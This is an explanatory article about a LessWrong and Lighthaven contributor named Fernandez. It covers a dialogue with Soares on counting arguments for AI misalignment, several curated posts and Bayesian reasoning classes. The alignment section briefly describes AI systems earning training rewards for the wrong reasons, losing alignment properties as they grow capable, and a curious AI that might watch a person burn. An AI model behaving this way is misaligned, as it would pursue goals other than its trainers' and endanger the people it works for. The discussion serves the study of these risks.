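One commenter, appalled by the numbers, argued that to move from one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to anything reasonable, Fernandez must have been more wrong than almost anyone who has ever stated a probability, and should have stopped trusting the method. Others answered that the figure was calculated within a simple model and didn't account for the chance that the model was wrong. Fernandez said this was the intended meaning. Soares said his own betting odds were nowhere near one in 2¹⁰⁰, partly because he might be wrong about what training favours.

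The critic was not satisfied, and objected to calling a half-baked heuristic a "model" and then giving its results so much weight. The objection is fair. Once everyone agrees that the number is not a real probability, it shows only that alignment would be unlikely if training were something like a lottery, and the dispute is about whether training is like that.

Another commenter made the more damaging point that the same argument would prove GPT-3 impossible, since far more programs score well in training than score well in a way that people find useful. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a staged dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, contains a similar argument. Its optimist points out that the vast majority of programs don't speak fluent English, yet deep learning finds ones that do.

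Soares has a partial answer. Training measures fluency directly, on text much like what the model will later produce, but it can't measure what an AI would do with far more power than it had in training. In an earlier post, Soares described a "sharp left turn", in which a system becomes generally capable and many of its earlier alignment properties break. GPT-3 shows that training can hit a narrow target that people can test, but it is weaker evidence about targets they can't test.

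Pope replied to this kind of worry in a 2023 interview on the AI-safety podcast AXRP, using the example of copying a painting. A machine that reproduces only the picture's appearance will miss the texture of the brushwork and the smell of the paint. Someone who repeats the process that produced the painting will match some of these too, even without knowing that they matter. The idea is that an AI that learns somewhat as people do may likewise pick up parts of human values that nobody thought to train for. How much it picks up depends on how similar the two learning processes are, and a partial match may not be enough.

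A third commenter proposed training many different models to see whether they behave alike in new situations. It would support Soares if their behavior differed widely, while close agreement would suggest that few solutions are available. This experiment would be more informative than the exponents, but it could not test how the models would behave if they were much more capable.

People also disagree about what to count. In a separate argument with Belrose and Pope, a critic objected that they had set up the counting argument badly by counting the mathematical functions a model might compute, and said that such counts are generally not well defined. Soares did not have a precise version of the counting argument either. He doubted that anyone could formalise the claim that there are many ways to do well in training, and asked why the matching claim about computer programs should seem any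 more formal.

### Where Fernandez and Soares differed

According to a reader's summary in the comments, Fernandez and Soares spent most of the conversation discovering that they both thought alignment by default was very unlikely. Fernandez then said that developers won't leave alignment to chance, but will use reinforcement learning to reward a system for behaviour they like, covering a great many of the things people want. After talking to Pope, Fernandez sometimes thought this might reproduce human values accurately enough. Soares replied that there are many ways to earn the rewards, so the system probably won't come to value what its trainers value. Fernandez agreed but didn't have a strong argument for that conclusion.

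Fernandez was thus more a sympathetic reporter of the optimists' case than a convert to it. When a commenter asked why the two had not simply read the essay by Pope and Belrose and spoken to them, Fernandez explained that the dialogue was about why conversations with Pope had changed Fernandez's mind "a fair bit", not about the essay. The dialogue therefore isn't a test of the essay's arguments, and it includes little of Belrose's own reasoning.

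Pope's approach also assumes that trainers know what to reward and want to reward it. Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* gives "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions" as one answer to the danger. A reader asked what would happen if somebody did. Soares's objection, by contrast, applies even to careful trainers, because a system can earn all the right rewards for the wrong reasons.

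The dialogue also covers how a mind's values change as it reflects on them. One suggestion is that most people share enough values and habits of reflection to end up with roughly the same values. An AI that started with different habits might end up with different values, even if it behaved well at first. One reader thought human agreement was plausible only at a high level of abstraction. For example, a person who loves seafood and a person who loves pizza would both be happy in a world where everyone can eat what they find tasty.

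The discussion of evolution also led readers to argue about curiosity. One commenter thought AI developers would make their systems curious to help them learn, and expected this to make alignment harder. A curious AI that found someone in a burning house might be torn between saving them and watching how people behave when they are on fire. Another reader objected that a rescuer needs curiosity to notice a nearby hose. The commenter replied that a sufficiently intelligent machine would look for the hose because it wanted to save the person, just as people read very boring books when they need the information in them. The reply is convincing, and it relies on the same distinction as the chess machine example, between wanting a result and wanting the feeling or belief that usually comes with it.

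One reader found Soares's reason for pessimism more persuasive than the counting argument. Soares said he did not think alignment was "all that hard", but he expected disaster because humanity would probably trip over at least one of many hurdles. If there were ten independent hurdles and a 90 per cent chance of clearing each, the chance of clearing them all would be about 35 per cent. Christiano's "saving throws" are nearly the opposite, since any one of them might be enough. He and Soares therefore disagree partly about whether safety needs every step to go right or only one.

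Later evidence supports the optimists on one point. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* puts the chance of trouble from models trained only to predict at 1–5 per cent, down from an earlier 5–10 per cent, because such training has kept producing predictors rather than agents with goals. But its author never expected most of the danger to come from such models. The result also doesn't show what happens when developers add reinforcement learning, the part of training that Fernandez and Soares disagreed about.

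In an undated notice, Fernandez recommended a LessWrong post arguing that some goals make sense only if the world contains certain patterns. Winning at chess, for example, makes no sense in a world without anything like boards, pieces and rules. Fernandez found it plausible that making sense of alignment is mostly a matter of finding the patterns alignment depends on. Fernandez also thought the post might help someone notice important flaws in the patterns that LessWrong's writers usually assume.

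## Work at LessWrong and Lightcone Infrastructure

Fernandez's later work took place on LessWrong and at Lighthaven, an event campus in Berkeley, California, both run by the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure. According to LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure*, the organization was announced on 1 October 2021, and its stated mission is to build infrastructure for people who are helping humanity's long-term future.

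Lighthaven covers about 30,000 square feet, and Lightcone rents it to other organisations for much of the year. According to LessWrong, it has operated since 2023 and has hosted the AI-safety training programme MATS, the forecasting conference Manifest, and LessOnline, Lightcone's own festival for bloggers.

Fernandez has picked posts for LessWrong to feature, and has hosted a reading group and taught classes at Lighthaven. It is unclear what title Fernandez held, whether Lightcone paid for any of this work, or when it began. The latest dated record of this work is from June 2025.

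Fernandez has also used the forum less officially. Fernandez opens the comment about arriving in 2009 by claiming to be "just some guy" who had been around for a while. In another comment, Fernandez urged a hesitant user to write a post, and offered either to publish it for them or to bet on whether its score would end up negative. Fernandez also posted a comic poem, addressed to people who like precision, defending pranksters and misfits. It admits that some of them have unkind motives but argues that without them the "pearl clutchers" would take over.

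### Choosing posts for LessWrong

Users publish hundreds of posts a month on LessWrong. The site's staff promote some of them as "curated" posts and usually explain why in a comment. Fernandez has written at least three of these comments.

One is about a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR rated tasks by how long they take human experts, then looked at which ones AI models could complete at a fixed success rate. The length of task that models could complete was doubling every seven months. Fernandez thought this gave a usable meaning to vague terms such as "human-level AI". It also suggested a standard form for forecasts: in X years, models will complete tasks that take an expert Y hours, with Z% reliability.

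At that rate, models would go from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks in 21 months, and to forty-hour tasks in about three years. Fernandez also praised the discussion under the post, where readers argued over whether the trend would change speed and perhaps become superexponential, meaning each doubling would take less time than the last. That would greatly change long forecasts. If the first doubling took seven months and each later one took 10 per cent less time than the one before, any number of doublings would fit into 70 months. The seven-month figure describes the trend when Fernandez wrote and is not a guide to the pace of AI today.

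Hours of work are also an incomplete measure of difficulty. An hour of surgery depends on years of training, while an hour of copying figures into a spreadsheet doesn't. Fernandez hoped METR would try other measures too, such as how long people take to become reliable experts in a field. That would distinguish the two kinds of work, but some skills that people acquire slowly are easy for machines. Chess takes people years to master, and a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Fernandez also suggested comparing how reliable experts and models are in the same field, which would account for experts' mistakes.

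Fernandez also curated a post about the patterns in the world that make alignment a meaningful goal. Fernandez liked that it started from "basic agency", a minimal idea of what it is to pursue a goal, and left aside the much harder job of formalising agency in full. Fernandez was unsure whether the minimal idea would be enough.

Fernandez also valued the post for stating openly what LessWrong's writers usually take for granted, including an analysis of optimisation in terms of compression. On this analysis, to optimise something is, roughly, to push it towards states that have a short description in some chosen code. In a code built around tidiness, "everything in its place" describes a tidy room completely, while a messy room needs a separate entry for each sock. But another code could give one particular mess a short description. The choice of code therefore largely determines what the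 goal is, and readers can question that choice only once someone has stated it.

### Evidence that might be wrong

The third notice concerns an old problem in Bayesian reasoning. Under the standard rule for learning, a person who observes evidence E replaces the probability of a hypothesis H with the probability of H given E. This treats E as certain. But people misread and mishear things, and once a probability reaches 1, no later evidence can lower it under the same rule.

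The usual repair comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. His rule lets the evidence itself have a probability, and takes a weighted average:

new P(H) = P(H given E) × new P(E) + P(H given not-E) × new P(not-E)

Suppose someone looks out at dusk and is 80 per cent sure that the pavement is wet. If rain is 90 per cent likely given a wet pavement and 5 per cent likely given a dry one, their new probability of rain is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 73 per cent. A closer look can still change the 80 per cent.

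In the curated post, Fernandez approached the problem by comparing a Bayesian reasoner to a prediction market, in which people trade tickets that pay a dollar if some statement is true. The price of a ticket serves as the market's probability for the statement. He concluded from the comparison that evidence and hypotheses can be objects of the same type, and that they differ in degree.

A hypothesis is like a trader with a modest budget, who gains or loses money as the hypothesis's predictions succeed or fail. Completely certain evidence is like a trader with unlimited money, who pushes a price to one dollar and holds it there. Uncertain evidence is like a trader with a large but limited budget, so the other traders can still move the price back.

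The post made Fernandez much more inclined to think that radical probabilism, which holds that learning doesn't require evidence that is certain, would be a fruitful research programme. Fernandez reasoned that unfruitful programmes rarely uncover deep similarities between fundamental things that seem very different. This is only modest support, because the similarity may come from the analogy. A market consists of traders and prices, so anything described as part of a market will look like one or the other. New results would be better evidence that the approach works.

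The market's tickets work much like the betting tickets in Fernandez's 2011 post on probability.

### The reading group at Lighthaven

At Lighthaven, Fernandez worked mostly with a reading group that met every Tuesday evening to discuss the Sequences. It was for newcomers and for longtime LessWrong users who wanted a refresher. Members read a few short essays beforehand, split into random groups to discuss them, and then had pizza and talked by the fireside. People who hadn't done the reading could still come, but had to do a "punishment".

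The hosts asked readers to look for each essay's most important point, a way to apply it to their own lives, and the essay's weakest point or error. The last request contrasts with the advice Fernandez received in 2009 to read the Sequences with some reverence.

In *Lighthaven Sequences Reading Group #8 (Tuesday 10/29)*, Pace, Aella and Fernandez (2024) announced a session on three of Yudkowsky's essays: "The Bottom Line", "Filtered Evidence" and "A Rational Argument". Twenty people had signed up. Ben Pace, who usually took part, had been ill for two weeks and wrote that Fernandez would lead that evening.

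The essays suited Fernandez as the substitute. They are about people who settle on a conclusion first and then collect arguments for it, as Fernandez had done when playing the dishonest debater in the debate experiments. A listener can learn little from such arguments, even if they are all true, because the speaker would have found some for the conclusion anyway.

Fernandez was still among the hosts the following summer, when Baker, Aella and colleagues (2025) announced another session in *Lighthaven Sequences Reading Group #38 (Tuesday 6/17)*. The announcement for *Lighthaven Sequences Reading Group #50 (Tuesday 9/23)* still describes a weekly meetup, and the dates show that the group met 46 more times in the 51 weeks after its fourth meeting.

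### The Bayesics

That fourth meeting, on 1 October 2024, included a class by Fernandez called "the Bayesics". It was held in Lighthaven's Eigen Hall at 7:30 pm, about when dinner arrived, according to the comments on *Lighthaven Sequences Reading Group #4 (Tuesday 10/01)* (2024). The class was for people who had heard of Bayes's theorem but didn't see why it was considered important. Fernandez promised them both an intuitive and a formal understanding, and a way to do Bayesian updates in their heads.

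The easiest way to do this is with odds. Suppose one restaurant in ten is excellent, so the odds of a restaurant being excellent are 1 to 9. Queues form outside 60 per cent of the excellent ones and 15 per cent of the others. A queue is four times as likely at an excellent restaurant, so seeing one changes the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. If the menu also has a feature three times as common at excellent restaurants, the odds become 12 to 9, or about 57 per cent.

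The second step works only if the two signs are independent. If people are queuing because of that feature of the menu, multiplying by both numbers counts some of the same evidence twice.

Fernandez taught a second class in the same place a week later, on 8 October. In the comments on *Lighthaven Sequences Reading Group #5 (Tuesday 10/08)*, Fernandez said the class would go a bit further than the first, with an explanation of proper scoring rules and some calibration training.

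A proper scoring rule scores forecasts so that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true probabilities. Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happens, so that saying 70 per cent earns 0.7 if the event occurs and 0.3 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is 70 per cent then does best, in expectation, by claiming to be certain that the event will occur.

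The squared-error rule, also known as the Brier score, removes this temptation. The penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The table uses another invented example to show what someone who believes an event is 70 per cent likely should expect under each rule.

| Stated probability | Expected reward, simple rule (higher is better) | Expected penalty, squared error (lower is better) |
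|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.30 |

An honest forecast of 70 per cent has a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09 seven times in ten and 0.7² = 0.49 three times in ten, which averages 0.21. A forecast of 90 per cent lowers the more common penalty to 0.01 but raises the other to 0.81, for an average of 0.25.

The same holds for any belief. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe.

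In *The Brier Score* (2023), a classroom exercise, imaginary teammates argue over how to forecast a coin toss. One wants to call tails certain, another wants to hedge at 50 per cent, and a third proposes 90 per cent as a compromise. Under a proper scoring rule, each of them should say what they believe. The exercise then reports that six tosses gave three heads and three tails, and asks whether this should change anyone's mind. It should, but not by much, because a coin that lands tails 70 per cent of the time will still split evenly in six tosses nearly one time in five.

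Proper rules differ in how harshly they penalise overconfidence. *Scoring Rules* recommends the logarithmic rule, in which the score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. In its example, a forecaster gives 20 per cent to rain, 30 per cent to snow and 50 per cent to neither. If it snows, the score is log(0.3), or about −1.2. A forecaster who had ruled out snow would score minus infinity, whereas the squared-error penalty for a yes-or-no question never exceeds 1. The logarithmic rule therefore suits people who share the worry about treating anything as certain.

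The class practised with a game called "two lies, a truth, and a probability". The name suggests a version of the party game in which a player makes three statements and the others give the probability that each is true. The aim of calibration training is that about 70 per cent of the things a person calls 70 per cent likely turn out to be true.

Calibration alone is easy in such a game. One statement in three is true, so a player who says "one third" to every statement will be perfectly calibrated without learning anything about anyone. The squared-error rule gives that player an average penalty of 0.22 per statement. A player who can read faces well enough to say 80 per cent and be right 80 per cent of the time gets 0.16 on those statements. But someone who says 80 per cent and is right only half the time gets 0.34, which is worse than saying "one third" every time.

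A scoring rule would also have been useful in Fernandez's earlier work on debate and disagreement. If a reader's probability for the right answer fell from 40 to 20 per cent, the squared-error penalty on that answer would rise from 0.36 to 0.64. Averaging such changes over many readers and questions would show whether the arguments were helping, and by how much.
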